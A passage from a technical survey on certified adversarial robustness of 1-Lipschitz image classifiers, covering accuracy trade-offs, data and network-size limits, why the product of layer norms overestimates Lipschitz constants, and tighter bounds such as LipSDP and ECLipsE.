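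On CIFAR-10 with the real labels, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy with a well-chosen loss. Good ordinary networks reach about 95%, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the constraint lowers accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, narrowed the gap with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant. If the constant is zero, the overall scale of the scores doesn't affect the loss, so tiny margins aren't penalized and training can use the freedom described in the rescaling argument. With this setting, their 1-Lipschitz network reached 93.2% clean accuracy, compared with 94% for their ordinary network, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.0%. With a constant of 1/10, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, and no setting did well on both measures.

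The constraint lowered these networks' clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The low scores of many earlier networks may come more from their training setup than from the constraint. Prach and Lampert found that initialization and batch normalization caused most of the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, especially in short training runs.

Temperature, which sets how strongly the loss rewards large margins, moves a network along this trade-off. Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 without altering the training images. The table shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent. (Their τ multiplies the scores, so the temperature here is 1/τ.)

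| Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

The default temperature of 1 gave a clean accuracy 12 points below the best. But raising the temperature from 1/8 to 1/4 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and increased certified accuracy at 36/255 by 12 points.

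Part of the trade-off arises because the certificates understate the low-temperature network's robustness. At a temperature of 1/8, the network classified 52.5% of the images correctly under an attack of size 36/255 but certified only 30.8%. At a temperature of 4, the figures were 39.5% and 37.0%.

A further experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, changed the temperature of the loss during training, from 1 to 1/2 for one network and from 1/4 to 1/2 for another. Both networks reached about 77% accuracy, and they agreed on 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature seems to determine where a network ends up on the trade-off curve between accuracy and robustness. Larger networks moved the whole curve towards higher accuracy and robustness.

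### Distance between classes

Two images with different labels that are a distance 2r apart cannot both have a certified radius above r. High certified accuracy would therefore be impossible if many images in a dataset had neighbours this close with a different label.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used the maximum norm to measure how far images are from the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet classes.

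| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Half that distance | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, half the smallest distance is larger than the usual attack radius. On all four datasets, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label was slightly larger than the distance in the table.

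Yang and colleagues also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Give each class the score

(distance from x to the nearest image of that class) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score. At an image of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the score of y remains the lowest.

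Euclidean distance is never smaller than maximum-norm distance, so these measurements imply that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance. This guarantees that a certified radius of 0.106 is possible, but the usual radii include 36/255, which is about 0.141. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that certified almost all CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 1. Any two of those certified images with different labels must be at least 2 apart, far more than the usual radii require.

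The distance between classes therefore can't explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least for the training images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes themselves may be closer together than the samples are. Their classifier also depends on the distance to every image a class could contain, and nobody has all those images.

### The size of the network

A robust classifier may exist but require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d input values each. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

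Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The parameters have a limited size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any L-Lipschitz function is almost constant on random inputs. The probability that it differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c.
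- The labels contain noise that the inputs do not explain.

Random labels of 1 and −1 show why the bound holds. A smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs, so it is unlikely to be near 1 at half of the training inputs and near −1 at the other half. The chance that a given L-Lipschitz function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

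Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant Lipschitz bound takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke showed that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for suitable input distributions, because a model can store every training example and place a smooth bump around each. They also proved a version for deep networks in which depth has little effect if the product of the layer norms stays bounded, as it does with norm-bounded layers.

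The bound concerns regression, where the labels fix the scale of the scores. A 1-Lipschitz classifier with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 can be right every time, but its squared error against labels of 1 and −1 is about 0.98. The theorem therefore limits margins, not clean accuracy. *The Price of Robustness* treats classification directly. According to Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, it considers classifiers that fit n examples and come from a set of e^p candidates, with p at least n, and bounds their average distance to the decision boundary by a quantity of order p/(n√d).

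The law is hard to apply to a particular network. Bubeck and Sellke tried this for MNIST, in what they call a "highly speculative" discussion. In earlier adversarial training experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. By their estimate, a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters if the images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions instead of 784. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters.

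The proven constants are much less informative. In Peter's version of the bound, a factor of ε/512 multiplies the square root. For CIFAR-10 with c = 1 and ε = 1, its largest possible value, the guaranteed bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true threshold may be far higher, but the theorem as proven does not show that any existing network is too small.

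The factor d also depends on isoperimetry, an assumption that natural images may not satisfy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes this assumption, and Peter gives the resulting bound as ε√(n/p), without the d. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models remained non-robust however many parameters they had.

### The amount of data

Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In their example, each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an unknown rule φ assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number δ times the label. An ordinary classifier needs only the sign of the last coordinate. A perturbation of size δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn φ, whose labels for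 unseen combinations cannot be inferred from the training examples.

With 50,000 examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions. The examples cover at most 1.2% of the 2²² ≈ 4.2 million combinations. On the rest, a robust classifier does no better than chance, so its accuracy averaged over all possible rules is below 51%.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

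| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance but are enough for 85% clean accuracy. A robust classifier can't use them because small perturbations can overwrite them, so it has to learn from the stronger components, which is harder.

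One experiment measured the effect of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. If this continued, going from 62% to 90% would take almost 50 times as much data. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

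The curve flattened near 100% on MNIST, which is easier, and started almost flat near chance on CIFAR-100. After long training, convolutional and fully connected networks performed similarly, although convolutions usually help ordinary image classifiers a great deal. When Prach and Lampert added generated images, the estimated robustness of randomized smoothing also rose with the amount of data. Smoothing puts no norm constraint on the layers, so the need for data is not specific to 1-Lipschitz networks.

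Results from Béthune and colleagues suggest that extra data helps less when the loss prevents a close fit. The researchers increased the training set from 2% to 100% of CIFAR-10, between five and six doublings. At a temperature of 1/4, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 27.4% to 42.9% (about 2.7 points per doubling). At a temperature of 4, it rose from 30.2% to 37.0% (1.2 points per doubling).

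They also proved that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin can learn from finitely many examples, however large the network. But their measure of how many examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of input values, so the guarantee has no practical use for images.

### Underfitting or too little data?

If the constraint made networks too rigid, they would do badly on the training images as well as on new ones, and some evidence suggests that this happens. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert wrote in 2023 that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing. Huster and colleagues had earlier seen their ReLU networks fail on training images when they tightened the product bound.

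A year later, Prach and Lampert's own experiments suggested the opposite. Their convolutional network certified 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images at 36/255 but only 62% of the test images. The network that certified almost every training image at a radius of 1 also did much worse on test images. They concluded that capacity is "not the current bottleneck". These networks trained for up to 3,000 passes, compared with 1,000 for the earlier ones. Prach and Lampert also left the training images unaltered and demanded very large margins, to fit the images as closely as possible. Underfitting in shorter runs may therefore come from slow optimization rather than a lack of expressive power.

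Too little data is the best-supported explanation for low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test accuracy in adversarially trained networks, and used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to reduce it for two training methods. But a network needs less capacity to memorize 50,000 images than to represent the classes they come from, so network size could become the limit with many more images. Prach and Lampert did find that the gains from generated images eventually diminished when they kept the network the same size.

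An experiment would have to rule out the other causes to show that the constraint itself limits accuracy. Researchers could use an artificial task in which the classes are always more than 2r apart, so a perfect robust classifier exists. They could draw new examples at every training step, so data never runs out, and tune the loss for radius r. Suppose the constrained networks' certified accuracy at r still levelled off well below 100%, even with much larger networks and different optimizers. If unconstrained networks trained on the same examples came close to 100%, and a complete verifier confirmed their robustness, the layer constraints would be the likely cause.

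A proof that no network of a given design can certify such a task would be even stronger. Such a proof exists for MaxMin networks and the function N, but it does not apply to bounded inputs such as images.

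## Why is the product of layer norms a loose bound?

A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, so a bound that is ten times too large makes every radius ten times too small. The product of layer norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if, near some input, every layer in turn stretches a small change as much as it can.

The chain rule makes this condition precise. For a ReLU network with K linear layers, the Jacobian at almost every input is

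W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is active at that input and a 0 for every other neuron. The true constant is the largest spectral norm that this product reaches at any input. The product bound uses only the norms of the W's. It ignores their directions, the biases, and which neurons can be active together.

### Misaligned directions

Suppose the first layer multiplies a vector by the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0.1) and the second multiplies it by diag(0.1, 1). Both matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. Together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1 and the bound is loose by a factor of 10. Five such pairs in a row have a true constant of 0.00001, but the bound is still 1.

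A network of square matrices without activations that returns its input unchanged has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the product bound for such a network is also 1 only if every matrix has a condition number (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) of 1. The other layers must undo whatever a layer W does. Multiplied in the right order, they give W⁻¹, so the product of their norms is at least ‖W⁻¹‖₂. The full product bound is therefore at least ‖W‖₂ · ‖W⁻¹‖₂, which is the condition number of W. For example, a single layer with singular values 10 and 0.1 makes the bound at least 100.

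### How far can an activation realign two layers?

An activation between two layers can change how the directions they stretch most align. Let u be the output direction that the first layer stretches most, and v the input direction that the second layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman pointed out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the product bound is exact only if the activation's derivative maps u to v. But this derivative is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink the entries of u.

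If each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, the share of the stretch that survives is the absolute value of

σ₁u₁v₁ + σ₂u₂v₂ + … + σₙuₙvₙ,

where σᵢ is the slope of the i-th activation. For u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, −0.6), the two products are 0.48 and −0.48. With both neurons active they cancel and nothing survives, while switching off the second neuron leaves 0.48. In general, the largest possible share comes from keeping all the products of one sign and switching off the rest.

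Virmaux and Scaman calculated this share for random directions. In a wide layer, the entries of a random unit vector behave like independent standard normal variables divided by √n. The absolute value of a standard normal variable averages √(2/π), so if we multiply the matching entries of two such vectors, the absolute values of the n products add up to about 2/π. About half of this total comes from the positive products, so the best choice of slopes keeps 1/π, or 32%.

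A network with K linear layers has K − 1 activation layers, so in this setting the product bound exceeds SeqLip by a factor of about π^(K−1), or 97 for five layers. Virmaux and Scaman designed SeqLip, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and chooses the worst-case activation slopes for each pair separately. The true constant can be smaller than SeqLip, so the product bound is loose by at least this factor.

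The calculation assumes wide layers, independent random directions, and second singular values that are negligible compared with the first. If every layer's second singular value is a tenth of its first, the theorem guarantees a factor of only 0.54 per activation layer instead of 0.32. If it is half of the first, the theorem guarantees no improvement at all. Trained networks fell far short of the ideal reduction. For a network with ten linear layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer, that reduction would be π⁹, or about 30,000, but SeqLip was only 7.8 times smaller than the product bound.

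### Inactive neurons

The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) outputs 0 for every x, because the inner ReLU never gives a negative number and so the outer ReLU never receives a positive one. Its true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is one million because the two weights each have size 1,000.

A neuron can also be steep only for values that it never receives. Kuang and colleagues give an example, which in simplified form is

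1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(s)),

where s is the output of an earlier part of the network. This function falls with a slope of −1,000,000 while s is between 0 and 1, and is constant everywhere else. If s always stays above 1, the output never changes. Finding out whether s can enter the steep interval requires knowing which values all the earlier layers can produce, and the weights of these two neurons don't contain that information.

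### Rescaled neurons

Because ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for every positive c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 does not change the network's function.

Rescaling neurons can change the product bound even when the network still computes the same function. Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and the weight matrices before and after it are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix. The bound is 1, which is also the true constant. Rescaling the first neuron by 100 turns the matrices into diag(100, 1) and diag(0.01, 1). The second matrix's norm stays at 1 because the second neuron wasn't rescaled, so the bound rises to 100. Rescaling both neurons by 100 would instead give norms of 100 and 0.01 and leave the bound at 1. Kuang and colleagues state the general result that every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product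 bound.

Training leaves some of this excess in the bound. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three weight matrices and 100 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, and its product bound was 26.78. By searching for better scales for the individual neurons, they lowered the bound to 21.94 without changing the function the network computes.

### Biases

The product bound ignores biases, but they determine where each neuron is steep. The function tanh has a slope of 1 at zero and flattens quickly on both sides. Add up 100 copies,

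tanh(x + b₁) + tanh(x + b₂) + … + tanh(x + b₁₀₀).

Suppose a tanh network with one hidden layer has a column of 100 ones as its first weight matrix and a row of 100 ones as its second. Each matrix has a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. If every bias is 0, the function is 100 · tanh x and the bound is exact. If the biases are 10 apart, each neuron flattens out before the next one becomes steep, and the true constant is barely above 1. The bound is still 100 because it depends only on the weights, so it is loose by a factor of almost 100. With d neurons, the factor is almost d.

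This kind of looseness requires at least two linear layers. Kuang and colleagues proved that the bound is exact for a single square layer with typical weights followed by an activation, because some input vector puts every neuron at the steepest point of its activation at once. Such a vector may not exist if the layer has 100 neurons but only one input.

Output weights of both signs make the effect stronger. Kuang and colleagues use ReLU neurons with output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. With 100 neurons, the bound is again 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the pairs no longer cancel for inputs between −1 and 1, where the slope is −50, so the true constant is 50. For an even number d of neurons, changing only the biases can raise the true constant from 0 to d/2 while the bound stays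 at d. Kuang and colleagues proved that the gap grows in proportion to the width for tanh and sine as well.

A bound that ignores biases is valid only if it holds for every possible choice of biases. For these 100 ReLU neurons, such a bound must be at least 50, even when the network's actual output is constant. This limitation also applies to tighter bounds based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices.

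### Why not compute the exact constant?

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. Their proof uses a network that adds up its hidden neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(m₁ · x) + ReLU(m₂ · x) + … + ReLU(mₙ · x).

At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors mᵢ of the active neurons. If the matrix with rows m₁, …, mₙ is invertible, every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest length among the sums of all subsets of the vectors.

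For m₁ = (3, 0) and m₂ = (−2, 1), the first vector has length 3, the second has length 2.24, and their sum (1, 1) has length 1.41. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 3, reached where only the first neuron is active, while the product bound is about 5.16. Two neurons give only three subsets to check, but 100 neurons give about 10³⁰. Finding the subset with the longest sum amounts to maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard.

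Unless P = NP, every upper bound on the Lipschitz constant computable in polynomial time must be loose for some networks. The theorem doesn't establish how loose it has to be, or whether trained networks are among the hard cases.

### Measured looseness

The true Lipschitz constant is usually unknown, so researchers measure the looseness of the product bound by its ratio to another bound. If that is another upper bound, the ratio gives the minimum looseness, because the true constant may be lower still. The ratio to a lower bound, such as the steepest slope found by a search, gives the maximum looseness.

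The best measurements come from small networks with two inputs, where a grid search over the input plane gets very close to the true Lipschitz constant. Virmaux and Scaman trained such networks, with 20 ReLU neurons per hidden layer, to fit a randomly generated function. The table's last row is from Kuang and colleagues, and the others are from Virmaux and Scaman.

| Network | Product bound | Reference value | Ratio | Looseness |
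|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33.04 | 6.56 (grid search) | 5.0 | About the ratio |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134.4 | 7.1 (grid search) | 19 | About the ratio |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 294.6 | 6.51 (grid search) | 45 | About the ratio |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 (grid search) | 1,126 | About the ratio |
| MNIST convolutional, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 107.8 (steepest slope found) | 42,000 | At most the ratio |
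| MNIST convolutional, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 (SeqLip) | 5.4 | At least the ratio |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million (SeqLip) | 6.6 | At least the ratio |
| MNIST fully connected, 3 layers | 26.78 | 17.88 (semidefinite programming) | 1.5 | At least the ratio |

For the ten-layer convolutional network, the looseness could be between about 5 and 42,000. The upper figure is probably much too high, because the same search method found only about a third of the true slope in the ten-layer network with two inputs. The lower figures for the convolutional network and AlexNet, an early image classifier, are not strictly proven, because Virmaux and Scaman approximated SeqLip for large networks. They left open whether the product bounds of large image classifiers are close to the true constants or far above them.

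Kuang and colleagues give a much wider range for the observed looseness, from 10² to more than 10²⁰. Both figures compare the product bound with another upper bound. The lower one probably comes from Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018). In *RecurJac*, they bounded every entry of the Jacobian for networks of five to ten layers on MNIST and CIFAR. With distances measured in the maximum norm, the product bound was orders of magnitude larger than their own global bound.

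The figure of 10²⁰ comes from a network with 100 hidden layers and random weights, so it doesn't describe a trained classifier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) reports the figure in a comparison between the product bound and LipSDP, its own method based on semidefinite programming, applied to sub-networks of six layers.

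Fazlyab and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, and concluded that LipSDP came very close to the true constants. Their evidence is that its bounds were close to ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖₂, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But this norm can exceed the true constant. For ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), the norm is one million and the true constant is 0. LipSDP's bound can't fall below the norm either, because it must hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, for which the network's constant is exactly ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖₂. The close match therefore shows that the bounds were almost as low as LipSDP could make them, but the true constants could still be lower.

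### Depth and the effect on certificates

Looseness multiplies across layers, just as the norms do. In the networks with two inputs, a factor of about 1.5 per layer explains the looseness at four layers (1.5⁴ ≈ 5), and a factor of about 2 per layer explains it at ten (2¹⁰ = 1,024). From four layers to ten, the true Lipschitz constant rose from 6.56 to 17.1, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold.

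Even the factor of 10²⁰ arises if the norm of each of 100 layers exceeds the layer's actual stretch by a factor of only about 1.6. This is unsurprising for random weights, because a large square matrix of independent normal entries stretches one direction about twice as much as a typical one, and the output of one random layer rarely points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

If a bound overestimates a network's Lipschitz constant by some factor, it shrinks every certified radius by the same factor. For example, if the true constant is 1 but the bound is 40, certifying an image at radius 36/255 requires a margin of 8 instead of 0.20.

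The ranking of images by certified radius stays the same, but certified accuracy at a fixed radius can drop to zero if no margin reaches the higher threshold. A factor of 40 is realistic, since Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated it for their small MNIST network after ordinary training. By their estimates, using the true global constant would have raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to about 0.5 without changing the network.

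### What orthogonal layers fix

Square orthogonal matrices stretch every direction equally, so successive layers can't be misaligned. They also rule out the rescaling of individual neurons, because every row must have length 1. But ReLU can still switch neurons off. MaxMin and the absolute value avoid this because their Jacobians are orthogonal at almost every input.

The product bound is exact if the activation is norm-preserving, no layer has more outputs than inputs, and the rows of every weight matrix are perpendicular with length 1. The network's Jacobian J then satisfies JJᵀ = I at almost every input, so its spectral norm is 1, which equals the product of the layer norms, whatever the biases are.

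Layers that widen the signal reintroduce some of the looseness. Luo and colleagues note that a matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some directions to zero, even if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. For example, the column (1, 0) sends x to (x, 0), and the row (0, 1) then keeps only the second entry. Both matrices have norm 1, so the bound is 1, but the output is always 0.

Biases matter again too. A network can send x to two neurons with weights of 1/√2, shift the second by a bias, take absolute values, and combine the results with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2. It computes

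(|x| − |x − t|)/2,

where t depends on the bias. Both weight matrices have norm 1. If t = 0, the two terms cancel and the true constant is 0. For any positive t, the slope is 1 between 0 and t, so the bound is exact.

In practice, the remaining looseness can be small. The slopes Anil and colleagues observed in their orthogonal MNIST classifiers imply that the bound was too large by a factor of at most about 1.25 with ReLU and 1.1 with a sorting activation. Both factors are far below the factor of 40 in the ordinary MNIST network, although the networks also differed in other ways.

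## Can the bound be made tight?

There are two ways to get a tighter Lipschitz bound. One is to take a finished network and replace the product of layer norms with a more careful calculation, which can take minutes even for a small network. The other is to keep the product bound and train a network for which it is nearly exact. This adds almost no computation to each prediction, but the network has to be trained this way from the start.

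### LipSDP

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, uses a fact that the product bound ignores, which is that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease and never have a slope above 1. If a neuron's input changes by s and its output by t, then t lies between 0 and s, so

t(s − t) ≥ 0.

For example, if the input of a ReLU rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so s = 4, t = 3 and the product t(s − t) is 3. Every neuron has a quadratic constraint of this kind.

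A network with one hidden layer computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the activation. Moving the input by δ changes the inputs of the hidden neurons by s = W₁δ and the network's output by W₂t. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and non-negative weights λᵢ, one for each neuron, such that

ρ‖δ‖² − ‖W₂t‖² ≥ λ₁t₁(s₁ − t₁) + λ₂t₂(s₂ − t₂) + …

for every δ and every t, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For changes that it can produce, the right side is never negative. The left side is then never negative either, so √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

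Moving every term to the left side gives a quadratic expression in the entries of δ and t. This expression is nonnegative for all δ and t exactly when a certain symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on ρ and the λᵢ, has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve to its global minimum.

Take f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). The weight matrices are the column (2, 1) and the row (1, −1), so the product bound is √5 × √2 ≈ 3.16. With ρ = 4, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4,

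4δ² − (t₁ − t₂)² = 2t₁(2δ − t₁) + 4t₂(δ − t₂) + (2δ − t₁ − t₂)² + 2t₂².

The first two terms on the right are the neurons' constraints and the last two are squares, so none of them is negative. The output therefore changes by at most 2|δ|, and the bound is 2.

The true Lipschitz constant of f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) is 1, because f(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. LipSDP cannot compute this value because it doesn't use the biases. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 10) has the same weights and a slope of 2 between 0 and 10, so any valid bound that ignores biases must be at least 2 for both functions.

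For a deeper network, LipSDP puts the constraints of all layers into one large matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, and LipSDP-Network adds constraints that link pairs of neurons. They presented the last as the most accurate, but it is not valid in general. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, avoid it because *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) had reported counterexamples. The added constraint is

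(t₁ − t₂) · ((s₁ − s₂) − (t₁ − t₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's rises from −2 to −1. The inputs change by s₁ = s₂ = 1 and the outputs by t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0, so the left side is −1. Fazlyab and colleagues used the other two versions on trained MNIST networks, so those results are unaffected.

The main problem is the size of the program. With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and more than 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds. The multiplication brings back the looseness of the product bound wherever two pieces meet. Later work has improved the speed, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP-based methods as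 much less scalable than the product bound.

### ECLipsE

In LipSDP's large matrix, each layer shares entries only with its neighbours. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) uses this structure to replace the large condition with one small condition per layer. Together, the small conditions are equivalent to the large one, so this step does not loosen the bound. ECLipsE then chooses the weights λᵢ one layer at a time, whereas LipSDP optimizes them all together. For each choice, ECLipsE uses no weight matrix beyond the next layer's.

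The product bound passes a single number from layer to layer, the maximum length of the change. ECLipsE passes on a matrix that describes an ellipsoid containing every possible change, so the next layer's bound can also account for direction. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all neurons in a layer the same weight and computes that weight from a formula instead of a semidefinite program. For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), ECLipsE gives 2, the same as LipSDP, and ECLipsE-Fast gives about 2.35.

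Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of up to several thousand times for ECLipsE, depending on the version and the network, with bounds close to or tighter than those of leading methods. Because ECLipsE's weights also satisfy LipSDP's condition, its bound can't be tighter than that of LipSDP-Neuron solved exactly on the whole network. Where its bound was tighter, the comparison must have been with another method, or with LipSDP split, simplified or solved inexactly.

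Kuang and colleagues compared neuron rescaling with ECLipsE on an MNIST network. Rescaling lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds to reach a bound of 17.88. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. They add that the remaining gap almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer.

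Dividing by 17.88 instead of 26.78 makes every certified radius about 50% larger, but computing the smaller bound took almost as long as training the network, about five minutes.

### Sorting and reflecting activations

LipSDP's constraint does not fit MaxMin, GroupSort or Householder activations, because each output depends on several inputs. Pauli, Havens and colleagues derived constraints for these activations in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*. For example, sorting leaves the sum of a group unchanged and never moves two vectors further apart. Both facts can be written as quadratic constraints on the changes s and t. The extended method also covers residual networks and bounds in the maximum norm.

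One could instead rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs and apply the original LipSDP. Pauli and colleagues object that this is too pessimistic and fails even to show that MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz. That must depend on how one rewrites it. Let r = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so that MaxMin sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + r, x₂ − r). If the input changes by δ, x₂ − x₁ by s and r by t, the squared length of the output's change is

‖δ‖² − 2t(s − t),

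which is at most ‖δ‖². This version gives the correct bound with the ordinary ReLU constraint.

For MaxMin networks with orthogonal weights, the product bound is already close to exact. The extension should help most when the weights are unconstrained.

### Local bounds

A local bound around one input can be much smaller than a global one. The function ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 10) has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but both neurons output 0 for every x within 1 of −5, so its local Lipschitz constant there is 0.

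A program can find such neurons by starting from the ball around the input and computing, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could receive. It then deletes the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to constant neurons and multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices. The resulting bound can still be loose. Within 1 of x = 20, both neurons are active, so the program deletes nothing and the bound stays at 3.16, although the slope is 1. The ranges also widen as the ball grows, and Kuang and colleagues note that the method stops being informative for large regions.

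Huang and colleagues trained networks with local bounds in 2021. According to Leino's *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), such methods reach certified accuracy similar to that of global bounds, but certification is significantly slower. A global bound needs only one calculation after training, while a local bound needs one for each image, or 10,000 for the CIFAR-10 test set. Hu, Zou and colleagues add that the approach may require a bounded activation during training, which is flat above a certain value as well as below zero and so lets more neurons count as constant.

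The extra work of computing a local bound may also be unnecessary. Leino and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of inputs, anything that can be certified for one network with a local bound can be certified with a global bound for some other network that makes the same predictions.

### Training against the product bound

GloRo training includes the product bound in the loss, so lowering the bound can reduce the loss. Training can lower the bound by making the function flatter, or by moving to weights with smaller norms that compute nearly the same function, which only brings the bound closer to the true Lipschitz constant.

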